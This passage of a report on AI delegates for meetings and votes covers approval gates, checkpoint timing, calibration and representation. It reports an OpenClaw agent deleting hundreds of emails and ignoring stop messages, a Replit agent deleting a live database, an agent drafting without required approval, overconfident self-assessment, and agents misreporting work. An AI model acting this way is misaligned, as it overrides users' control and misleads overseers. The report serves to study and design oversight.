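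Zhang and Xu also hold that permission to summarise messages should not automatically include permission to send them. Similarly, in a meeting, permission to report Maria's position does not include permission to change it. They would apply a stricter standard when an agent moves from handling information to acting, and a stricter one still if the act is irreversible, financially material, legally significant or potentially harmful to third parties.

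The items on their list are all kinds of act, so they reflect H and ignore p. This makes the list easier to apply, since a program can usually recognise a payment without estimating how likely it is to be a mistake. But a delegate could invent Maria's opinion of a new product without needing confirmation, unless the opinion materially affected someone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* covers this gap by reserving novel and low-confidence actions for human review, along with high-impact, irreversible and external ones.

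Whoever applies the criteria also has to decide how much risk to accept. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people may differ more or less, but if a company sets one threshold for every principal, it will probably suit few of them.

### When the delegate judges its own uncertainty

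A delegate could ask the person it represents whenever it is unsure, as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed for AI systems that vote. This works only if the delegate can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks. After an agent finished a task, a second agent running on the same model examined the result and estimated the chance that it was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher.

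An agent that reports 73% confidence implies a p of 27% in the rule, but p actually averages 65% for such tasks. If the rule required approval when p was above 40%, the agent would skip review on a typical task that needed it.

This kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to correct on average. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical adjustment removed nearly all of it. But an adjustment can't show which results are wrong. Given one success and one failure, the reviewing agents gave the success the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the agents to look for bugs helped somewhat, reducing the share of failures to which they gave an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%.

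*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks tested, regardless of the method used to ask for it. The model is about a year old, and its successors solve far more of these tasks, so the gap may have narrowed.

This would probably be harder for delegates than it is for programmers' agents. No test can show whether Maria would have said something, so developers have little to train or measure a delegate's confidence against. It seems sensible to add a statement to the review list when the delegate is uncertain about it, but never to remove one that is there for another reason just because the delegate is confident.

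### When to check a task with many steps

The basic rule applies to each statement separately, but preparing for a meeting takes several steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) models when a person should check an agent's progress on this kind of task.

In an initial study, eight people supervised agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Most followed the same cycle. They checked whether the result looked right, went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected the agent, and waited while it redid the work from that point. Seven disliked checking only at the end. But checking every step is tedious too, and one participant said they would rather do the task themselves.

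The model looks for the schedule of checks that takes the least time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + F + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm step j, and P is the chance that every step since i is right. If they are all right, the user continues from j, and V(j) is the expected time from there under the best schedule. The sum covers the cases where a step is wrong, and Q(m) is the chance that the first error is at step m, for each m from i + 1 to j. The user then spends D(m) finding the error and F explaining the correction, the agent spends R(m, j) redoing steps m to j, and the user continues from the last good step, m − 1. A program solves this by working backwards from the end of the task.

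Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with five steps that succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step. They leave out F because the user has to correct every error no matter when the check comes. When only the last step remains, confirming it takes one unit. There is a 15% chance that the step is wrong, in which case diagnosing and redoing it take two more units and the user returns to the same point. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), or about 1.5 units.

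Working back to the start gives a plan with a first check after step 2 and, if that check finds no errors, the next one at the end. The expected time is about 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The early check saves time because the first two steps are the least reliable and every later step depends on them.

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a single check at the end. The model's schedule reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it. It reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

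The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every run the researchers compared contained an error, but at the accuracy rates they assumed, roughly a third of runs would contain none, and extra checks on those runs only take up time. The experiment also didn't include a group that checked every step.

### Where the checkpoint model fails for speech

Under the model, an output is clearly right or wrong and the user can always tell which, so d in the basic rule is 1. Even in the tasks Zhou and colleagues studied, people failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight participants. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings, where, for example, the agent might choose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. Whether Maria "supports" a March release is at least as ambiguous, and if she hasn't thought about it, there may be no right answer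 for a reviewer to find.

The model also assumes that the agent can redo a step, so a mistake wastes only time. If the delegate agrees to a delivery date and Maria rejects it two minutes later, the delegate can withdraw the agreement, but the others now know that it would accept that date. Checking more often doesn't solve this, because every check in the model comes after the step.

The model still suits the preparation. A delegate might read the project documents, work out Maria's position, draft her main points, anticipate questions and write a briefing. Maria can have any of this redone because nobody outside has heard it. An early check on her position could also save her from correcting everything based on it. Once the delegate has spoken to others, its words can't be taken back, so any approval has to come beforehand. Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem of irreversible acts,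 and suggest that future systems include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

Statements that are each acceptable can still do harm together, so verifying one step doesn't establish that everything before it is fine. Suppose a supplier asks whether Maria could pay $40,000, then $50,000, then $60,000. No single answer reveals much, but the three together may reveal her limit.

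*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents that handle files and messages. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who sees only that step.

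Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each. Those who saw a plain approval prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the user's original instruction, the relevant history and a statement of the combined effect. People who got the same facts as a chronological log approved 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the information at all. The difference between those two ways of presenting the facts could be due to chance. A reviewer approving Maria's answer about $60,000 should therefore see the first two answers as well.

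## How approval steps work before, during and after a meeting

Maria has decided that her delegate must not agree to a delivery date without her approval. Someone still has to decide what she sees when the subject comes up, what the delegate does while it waits, and what happens if she never answers. If she is on a plane when the request arrives, for example, the delegate could treat her silence as a yes, treat it as a no, or leave the matter open.

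| Design | What the reviewer sees | During the wait | What silence means | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | The limits, before the meeting | Nothing waits | The limits stand | A question comes up that the limits don't cover |
| Approved talking points | The wording, before the meeting | Nothing waits | The point stays out | The delegate uses a good sentence in the wrong place |
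| Standing rule | A class of actions, once | Only "ask" items wait | The last setting stays in force | "Allow" covers more than the principal had in mind |
| Live approval | Each statement, before anyone hears it | The meeting pauses or moves on | No | Approval comes too late |
| Live supervision | The conversation as it happens | Nothing waits | Yes | Watching takes as much attention as talking |
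| Deferral ("I will check with her") | The question, later | The question stays open | No answer yet | The others decide without her |
| Provisional statement | The statement and a deadline | Others plan around it | No, after the deadline | Others act before the deadline |
| Replay and correction | The record, afterwards | Nothing waits | Yes | Others have already acted |

### Before the meeting

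A written mandate takes little of Maria's time, because she writes it once and has nothing to approve during the meeting. She might allow the delegate to report ticket numbers and to accept a March release if the engineers fix the login fault first, but forbid it from agreeing to dates or discussing anyone's absence. If an engineer asks whether customers could test the new version in February, the mandate doesn't cover the answer. It needs a default for everything it leaves out, and the safest is to say that Maria will reply later.

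Approving talking points gives the person being represented more control, since she reads the actual wording, but it also takes more work. Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of preparation in *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, based on interviews with nine adults who speak through devices that read text aloud. Typing is slower than talking, so many of them store phrases before a meeting. They go over the previous meeting, study the agenda, write what they expect to need and play it back to hear whether it sounds right. One stored a phrase asking for further discussion before a vote.

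The participants described preparation as the most complex and time-consuming part of a meeting, and it still left gaps. One of them, Ranchero, asked how he was supposed to know what other people would say to him. Because an absent principal can't type something new when the conversation takes an unexpected turn, as these speakers can, her talking points have to cover more than theirs.

None of the nine participants used AI to speak. Their devices say exactly what they typed, so checking the text also checks the speech. This no longer holds if a delegate rephrases its talking points. Maria may approve "March is fine once the login fault is fixed", and the delegate may shorten it to "March is fine". She could ask for the exact wording every time, but the delegate would then sound stiff. She could also rehearse, as the participants do, by asking the delegate the ten most likely questions the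 day before and reading its answers.

Standing rules can conflict, so the order in which software applies them matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that checks the "never" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and sends anything left over to a person. Suppose Maria allows questions about the release and forbids any explanation of Ben's absence. If someone asks whether Ben's absence will delay the release, both rules apply. The gate checks the "never" rule first, so the delegate doesn't explain the absence.

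Huang and Zhou sort actions by impact and reversibility. They warn that very coarse categories block harmless actions, while very fine ones are tedious to maintain. An "allow" rule also doesn't expire unless someone sets an end date, so a permission Maria granted for one project in January will still apply to a different project in June.

### Approving or watching a live conversation

With live approval, the delegate sends each sentence to Maria's phone and says it only if she accepts it. This is safe but usually too slow for conversation. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took a median of 16 seconds to decide on an ordinary approval request, and more than 30 when the prompt contained enough history to judge it well. Those requests were about files and may take longer to judge than a sentence, but even a 20-second pause would be awkward in most meetings. CAPA, the meeting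 stand-in described earlier, needed about 11 seconds just to compose a remark. Live approval is better suited to email, or to a single decision the group is willing to wait for.

Live supervision removes the pause by letting the delegate speak unless someone stops it. Cheng, Shirado and Kasahara (2025), in *Conversational Agents on Your Behalf*, tested this with 18 pairs of people, each made up of a user and a partner. In five-minute voice calls, the user had to find out about a fictional student from the partner while secretly doing as many sums as possible. Each user handled one call alone, left one entirely to an agent, and shared one with the agent.

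The agent used recordings of the user's voice from an eight-minute practice conversation. When the partner finished speaking, it found the ten recorded replies closest in meaning to what the partner had said, and a language model chose one or none. In the shared call, the user could hear the conversation and read a live transcript. If the user spoke, the agent stopped. If the agent had no suitable reply, the screen background changed colour to signal that the user should step in.

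Users solved 33% fewer sums when they handled the call alone than when they left it to the agent. When they shared the call with the agent, they solved 36% fewer, so sharing didn't help them solve more sums than handling it alone, even though the agent spoke about 40% of the words on their side. Thirteen of the 18 users said sharing took more effort, and 11 felt they had to follow the conversation closely. Nine kept monitoring even when the agent's replies were fine.

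Despite all this watching, users rarely intervened. The agent gave about three replies in each shared call, and users interrupted it about once every two calls. Since silence counted as consent, an uninterrupted reply may have been one the user liked or one the user was too busy doing a sum to stop. The colour change didn't help users catch poor replies either, because it appeared when the agent found nothing suitable to say but not when it chose something unsuitable.

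The partners were no better as a check on the agent. Only three of the 18 suspected automation. Two knew the researchers' work, and the third heard the agent malfunction. After the researchers told them about the agent, 12 partners recalled replies that hadn't fit the conversation, but several had found innocent explanations for them at the time. When the agent repeated a question, for example, some assumed they had been unclear and explained again. The researchers deliberately hid the agent from these partners, so listeners who know that a delegate is speaking would probably be more suspicious.

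The experiment also shows that an approved talking point can be wrong for some of the conversations in which a delegate might use it. Every reply the agent used was something the user had said. Yet one partner referred to a student as "they" throughout, and the agent kept saying "he" because the user had said "he" about someone else.

These were short calls with no decisions to make, and every user was new to the system. People might watch less as they come to trust an agent, or more if a mistake could hurt them. Cheng and colleagues suggest letting the user preview and queue the agent's next replies, which would give the user some time before the listener hears them. They haven't tested this and note that it could add to the mental load.

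### Deferring and speaking provisionally

A delegate that says "I will check with her" avoids both pausing the meeting for approval and risking a wrong answer. The meeting continues with the question unanswered, and the absent person sees it later. In *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent*, the delegate replies "I'll get back to you on that!" to any question the absent person hasn't prepared for. Some people who tried it wanted their own delegates to do the same, particularly for important decisions.

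If an AI delegate says "I'll check with Maria", the others can still settle on a date five minutes later. The delegate can at least ask them to wait by saying "Maria will answer by noon on Thursday, so please keep the date open until then". Someone also has to make sure that the question reaches her. But a delegate that defers too often isn't worth sending. One participant complained that the delegate could only answer questions "instead of discussing with us".

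Deferring can also reveal information. If the delegate answers the supplier at once about $40,000 and $50,000 but has to check about $60,000, the supplier gets a clue to Maria's limit. A delegate that always defers on price would reveal less.

A provisional statement lets the others continue planning while approval is pending. The delegate might say, "Maria can offer 14 March, but the offer lapses at noon tomorrow unless she confirms it." Or it might say that the date stands unless she objects by noon. The two wordings have the same effect if Maria reads her messages. If she is ill and doesn't read them, the first loses a date that may have been good, and the second commits her to a date she has never seen. The first is better when a wrong commitment would do lasting harm.

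Neither version prevents a colleague from booking a venue at ten in the morning. Whoever writes up the meeting may also drop the word "provisional" and record only "Maria: 14 March". The delegate should therefore give the status and the deadline in writing as well as aloud. *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* proposes something similar, a symbol to distinguish replies the absent person has verified from those the stand-in generated.

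### Replaying the meeting and correcting it

*I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* also has the most detailed account of review after a meeting. It proposes Stand-in Enhanced Asynchronous Meetings (SEAM), which take place in virtual reality. The absent person sets answers to the agenda items beforehand. Afterwards, they watch the recording from where their stand-in stood and can confirm or amend what it said. The attendees then watch a shortened version of the meeting that includes the absent person's comments in full, and the exchange continues until the group has decided.

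The researchers tested parts of this with 45 people in two studies. In the first, 15 pairs planned a weekend with a fictional friend, Lee, who had sent a stand-in. The stand-in had one prepared answer each for the place, the activity and the food, and deferred on everything else. A researcher listened in and triggered each reply by hand. In the second study, 15 new people each watched two of these recordings as if they were the absent friend. They could pause the recording and add comments.

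The pairs treated the stand-in's words as those of Lee, their absent friend. One person switched from pizza to beef noodles after the stand-in pointed at the noodles, and 14 of the 15 pairs took Lee's preferences into account in their final plan. The 14 of 15 result is weak evidence of the stand-in's influence, because the researchers had told the pairs to consider all three people's preferences, and no comparison group received Lee's preferences in a written note. Only one participant is reported as wanting to check with Lee afterwards, so later checks would offer little protection if the stand-in were wrong.

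The people who watched later enjoyed being addressed, and 73% of them left comments. But the recording couldn't respond to them. One viewer said, "I'm not good at swimming", and then watched the others choose the beach. Whenever a viewer disagreed with the stand-in, the conversation still continued from the stand-in's answer, and several viewers felt that their comments were pointless.

Some of this disagreement arose because the viewers had not written the answers that the stand-in gave in their name. A real principal would disagree less often, but she would have the same problem when she did. If Maria's delegate wrongly accepts March early in the meeting, she has to undo everything the group then planned around it. SEAM's remedy is to send her comments back to the people who attended. The two studies didn't include that step, so they can't show whether a late correction changes a group's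 plans.

Watching a recording also takes time. The test meetings lasted about seven minutes, but if Maria sent a delegate to an hour-long meeting and then watched the whole recording, she would save no time. Participants asked for a way to jump to the important parts. The system could show Maria only what the delegate said in her name and the question that prompted each remark, which she could read in a few minutes. She would still have to check the remarks against her briefing for omissions.

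The people Beneteau and colleagues interviewed make corrections by email. One is often still typing when the host ends the meeting, and always follows up with the people who were there. Ranchero uses email to clarify what he had no time to say, and calls it "my best friend". An email goes directly to the people who need the correction, whereas they may never open a recording to see a comment on it. Beneteau and colleagues recommend that agents flag possible misunderstandings for follow-up. Without a flag, Maria may not know that there is anything to correct in what the delegate said.

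### What deployed agents offer

Most AI agents on sale today send emails, edit files or browse the web rather than speak in meetings, but their approval settings show what controls a company could buy now. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers and 21 production systems as of April 2026. Sixteen of the systems let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may open. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 accept written policies.

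In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

| Agent | How it handles approval | What the user can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Make sure that "Needs approval" always leads to a question |
| Claude Cowork | Asks for access, for example to a folder | Withdraw that access within the session |
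| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asks before every action that has a permission setting | Approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | Approve or refuse individual actions |
| Codex | Asks, or uses an optional AI reviewer | Turn on the AI reviewer for some tools and not others |

The first row matters most to someone in Maria's position. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. A draft is harmless until someone sends it, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked first. Companies change these products often, so some of the gaps may have closed since June.

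The two surveys don't fully agree. Wang and colleagues found no production system that relied on an AI model alone to judge whether an action matched the user's intent, and they take this as strong evidence that human participation works better. Only a month or two later, Michael and Roesner saw AI reviewers approving actions in both Claude and Codex. They note that an "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaves all approvals to a language model. Companies seem less united than Wang and colleagues suggest, and the products they sell are only indirect evidence of what keeps users safe.

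Both surveys find that permissions are easier to give than to take back. Wang and colleagues describe how each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, while nothing narrows it. They attribute the deletion of a live database in July 2025 to an overly broad setting that gave an agent from the coding platform Replit write access to the live system during development work. Only six of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

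Plain English is the most natural format for a mandate, and six of the proposals accept it, but it is difficult to turn English into rules that a program can enforce. Wang and colleagues cite a system called AgentSpec, whose automatically written rules covered about 71% of the necessary constraints. If a similar system translated Maria's mandate and the mandate contained ten limits, about three might be missing, and she wouldn't know which. None of the 21 proposals combines little effort for the user, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement.

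### An instruction to ask first, and a gate

Many products only give the agent the text of a written policy and rely on the agent to comply. Wang and colleagues consider this no better than asking the agent to promise to behave.

In February 2026, this kind of arrangement failed for Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions by chat message. According to her account, quoted by Willison (2026), she asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked well on a small test inbox.

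Her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation grew too long for the model to process at once. The software then "compacted" it, replacing the earlier part with a shorter version. Her instruction to wait was lost, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue saw this on her phone. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and then twice told it to stop. It carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

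The OECD entry describes the agent as ignoring a safety rule, a problem that a more obedient model might have helped with. Yue's explanation is that the rule was no longer in the text the model was working from. Even a perfectly obedient model could then have done the same, so her explanation points to a different remedy. It is harder to explain why her later messages had no effect, and her account doesn't say.

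The agent then apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. But that promise was only text in the conversation, so the next compaction could remove it too.

A gate would have protected the emails even after the agent lost the instruction. It is a separate program between the agent and the mail service that passes on a deletion request only if it has a record that Yue approved it. An even simpler gate is an account that can read mail but not delete it. A stop button should likewise cut off the agent's access instead of sending it a message that it might not act on.

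Approval gates are harder to build for speech than for commands. A program can recognise a command to delete an email because it always has the same form, but it can't reliably recognise a commitment. "We should be fine for the 14th" may be a promise or a guess, depending on what someone has just asked. A gate that sorts sentences by meaning has to use another language model, which brings back some of the uncertainty the gate was meant to remove.

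The software can still enforce some firm limits. It can restrict the delegate to a list of approved answers, although the delegate may still choose the wrong one. It can withhold private facts, since a delegate that has never received the reason for Ben's absence can't reveal it. It can also require Maria's own login for formal acts such as signing a contract or casting a vote. Everything else in the mandate remains an instruction, which the delegate will probably follow most of the time.

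### Showing the reviewer what an approval would do

A gate makes sure Maria gets asked, but she also has to understand what she is approving. The Cumulative Consent Ledger, the consequence-based prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, is meant to help her understand.

The screen begins with the user's original restriction, word for word, followed by the exact action, the file and the recipient. One statement of the combined effect appears directly above the buttons. In the invoice example from the previous section, the statement is that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind the statement to check it. The researchers leave the reviewer to judge whether the action breaks the restriction, so the prompt doesn't include a verdict.

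The facts in an approval request come from a recorder that logs what the agent did and never uses the agent's own description. This precaution is sensible because users often complain that agents misreport their work. The action stays blocked while the request waits. An approval covers only the version the reviewer saw, so if the agent changes the recipient afterwards, the software checks again.

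Reviewers with this screen approved far fewer harmful requests than those with an ordinary prompt, but they took about twice as long to decide. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% against 92%. When the harm depended on how several steps were linked, they still approved 7 of 30 harmful requests, as many as reviewers who had the same facts in a plain chronological log. A single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of events.

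The prompt also depends on software detecting the problem. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitoring program detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers let the program block actions by itself, the share of harmful actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The program also blocked actions when the evidence was incomplete.

A similar prompt for Maria's dealings with the supplier would be harder to build. Software can trace a file back to its source data, but it would have difficulty inferring everything a series of remarks reveals. A simpler version could show Maria the relevant line of her mandate above the delegate's earlier answers and let her draw the conclusion herself.

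## AI representatives in votes and group decisions

An AI delegate that votes for someone has to answer before the poll closes, whereas a delegate in a meeting can usually say that the person will reply later. The vote then becomes part of a total, so if the delegate votes the wrong way, colleagues are unlikely to notice that the choice was unusual for that person.

### Faithful to the outcome or to the voice

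Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge a representative by its effect on the group's decision. They imagine a group making the same decision twice, once with the real person and once with an AI representative in that person's place. The representative is faithful if the two decisions are, on average, equally good for the people involved. The gap between them is

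**max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(ω)] with the real people, E[Q(ω)] with representatives)**

Here ω is the decision, and Q scores it for each participant. The procedure τ, such as a vote or a mediator who drafts a compromise, turns what people say into a decision. L measures how far apart the two sets of scores are. Because the formula takes the maximum, a representative has to do well under every procedure in the set.

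A delegate can pass this test without sounding like the person. Suppose Maria's delegate explains in stilted English that the engineers must fix the login fault first, and the group postpones the March release. The delegate has represented her faithfully if she would also have persuaded the group to postpone. A delegate that reproduces her jokes but omits the login fault has not represented her faithfully. Jarrett and colleagues argue that requiring an exact copy of someone's speech is too strict, because much of the wording doesn't affect the decision. This requirement can also be too lenient, because small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion.

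Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of 1,662 discussions among groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. The participants wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers had language models write the criticisms instead. One participant had accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people away. A model trained on other participants' criticisms gave the mediator much the same objection in different words, writing that the tax should not be "so severe as to make people leave the country".

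The participants' predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all when the criticisms came from the trained models, but fell significantly when they came from untrained models. Another model made these predictions, since nobody asked the participants what they thought of the new statements.

When the researchers replaced only one person in a group, the choice of model made much less difference, apparently because the mediator disregards unusual criticisms. Judging delegates by outcomes can therefore miss their errors. If Maria's delegate votes against her wishes on a motion that passes by 70 votes to 30, the outcome is the same, but she would be right to complain. Such errors change outcomes mainly when many delegates make the same one.

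### How Habermolt takes part without its users

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents debate political and ethical questions for their users. When its builders described it in the paper *Habermolt* in May 2026, its 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates. Each agent first chats with its user and saves what it learns about the user's values in a "memory", a text document it draws on in every debate.

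The user then sets how often the agent looks for new debates. Each time, the agent joins the open debates where it judges that it has enough information about its user, and writes a short opinion from memory. The user takes no part and may not know that the debate exists. A user who cares about a topic can instead send the agent to a particular debate, and the agent first interviews them about the topic.

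Each debate produces one consensus statement. Any agent can propose a statement after reading the opinions, and every agent ranks the proposals. The platform then applies the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs. If one statement beats every other, it wins. If none does, the method compares chains of victories, and each chain is as strong as the number of winning votes in its narrowest win. For example, suppose nine agents rank three statements, and A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, because its direct win has a strength of 7 and B's chain to A through C has a strength of 5. A therefore wins.

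This result stays provisional unless the person who started the debate closes it. If an agent proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents reconsider. If a user edits what their agent contributed, the platform recomputes the winner. A user can therefore still change the result after a month away.

Habermolt sends each user a weekly email so they can see what their agent did and correct it. A language model compares every action the user hasn't reviewed with the agent's memory and estimates the risk that the action misrepresents the user. The email lists the riskiest action first, with a link to a page where the user can edit or withdraw it. This is a sensible way to use a few minutes of someone's attention, but if the memory is wrong, an opinion that matches it will look safe. The ranking also considers only the chance of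 an error, while the earlier rule for when to ask the user also counts the harm an error would do.

### Why the opinions were so alike

Habermolt's builders measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each debate were, with 1 as the highest possible score. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

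Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 from memory, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. But 36 people writing for themselves would be very unlikely to choose the same opening. A single model's tendencies don't seem to be the cause either, since agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, had a similarity of 0.747.

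Longer memories didn't help. Agents with more text about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, provide a simple model of how this could happen. On average, the view that a representative expresses is

**θ′ = λθ + (1 − λ)μ**

where θ is what the person wants, μ is what the AI assumes about people in general, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Suppose three people want to spend 20%, 50% and 80% of a budget on safety, the AI assumes 50%, and λ is 0.4 for each of them. Their representatives will ask for 38%, 50% and 62%. The average is still right, but most of the disagreement has disappeared. If the AI assumes 30% instead, they will ask for 26%, 38% and 50%, and the average is wrong too.

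In the model, explaining oneself to an AI takes effort, so people sometimes leave it to others. When two people both want more than the AI assumes, each may hope the other will do the explaining. When one wants more and the other wants less, they reveal more, because each wants to stop the other from shifting the decision further away. Overall, AI representatives never match the pair's preferences better than direct participation would, but they can still be worthwhile if taking part is burdensome.

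The model has only two people and treats a preference as one number. It also assumes that more information always brings the representative closer to the person, which doesn't fit well with the finding about long memories. Perhaps information helps only if it is about the question at hand. An agent would learn much more about Maria's views on AI safety from a short interview on that subject than from a long record of her views on schools.

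### Few users corrected their agents

Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted opinions through Habermolt-hosted agents had ever revised an opinion. Nobody had revised a ranking, although the rankings determine which statement wins.

This could mean the agents were nearly always right, but the few corrections on record suggest that users who looked often found something to fix. The builders examined 15 of users' complaints to their agents. About half followed a one-off email that pointed users to risky actions, so the complaints aren't typical of all opinions. Many were about overly strong claims. One correction changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another changed "always expose" to "generally expose", with an exception for national security. The builders may have encouraged such claims by instructing agents to state a clear position and never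 to write "however". This keeps opinions from being bland, but it also removes the qualifications people care about.

Complaining to the agent didn't always work. When one user objected that Soviet central planning had failed, the agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up.

Most corrections also update the agent's memory, which improves its future opinions but doesn't change its old ones. The average agent had contributed about 15 opinions, so one mistake in its memory could appear in a dozen debates, and the user would have to find and fix each one. The platform should ask users whether the agent made a mistake or they changed their mind, but it doesn't. An agent's mistake needs correcting everywhere, but if Maria supported a policy in March and opposes it in June, her March opinion was accurate when the agent gave it.

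### Being represented and taking part

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people in the United States each helped to divide budgets among AI safety priorities in three ways. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and drew up the budget on its own. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single model.

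On a separate satisfaction questionnaire, the representatives closed 68% of the gap between the single model and taking part, versus about 58% on the direct comparison just described. Participants rated the two kinds of discussion about equally fair.

Most participants agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately. Perceived accuracy explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction, so a more accurate agent might not close it. One participant wrote, "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion". But the budgets had no consequences, and nobody discussed anything with another human. People who had to live with the result might care more about accuracy.

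Giving everyone one agent doesn't give them equal influence. Anthis and colleagues ran 6,000 simulated discussions among agents based on Google's Gemini models. Having an agent brought the final budget 6.2 percentage points closer to what a simulated person wanted. Telling the agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 brought the budget about another 3.4 points closer, more than half the effect of having an agent at all. Agents also had more influence when told to be less cooperative or when they spoke later in each round. A final vote with one ballot each would restore some equality, but the wordier agents would already have influenced the options.

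### The case for delegates that vote

The main argument for voting delegates is that people have too little time to vote on everything that affects them. Vitalik Buterin applies this argument to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on proposals through blockchain software. In a post quoted in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, he wrote that members who are asked to decide something every week take part eagerly for about a month, then gradually lose interest and stop keeping up with the issues. In February 2026 he proposed giving each member a personal AI agent, trained on the member's past actions, that would vote for them and ask them when it was unsure.

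Most people who own company shares through a fund leave the voting to its managers. Some funds now let investors choose a voting policy from a short list, but *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2% of eligible investors did so in a trial by the fund company Vanguard. The paper suggests giving each investor an AI representative that would estimate the probability that the investor supports a proposal. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by how much each person has invested.

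Fulay and colleagues allow a fund either to add up its investors' probabilities of supporting a proposal or to round each one to a yes or no first, and this choice can greatly change the result. If each of 100 equal investors has a 60% chance of supporting a proposal, the fund finds 60% support by adding the probabilities but 100% by rounding them first.

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would extend the idea to whole countries. Every citizen would have an agent that votes on each piece of legislation. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their agents and when to step in. Lavi assumes that developers will have solved problems such as bias and invented facts, but still worries about manipulation, the secrecy of the ballot, and whether anyone powerful enough to set up such a system would want to.

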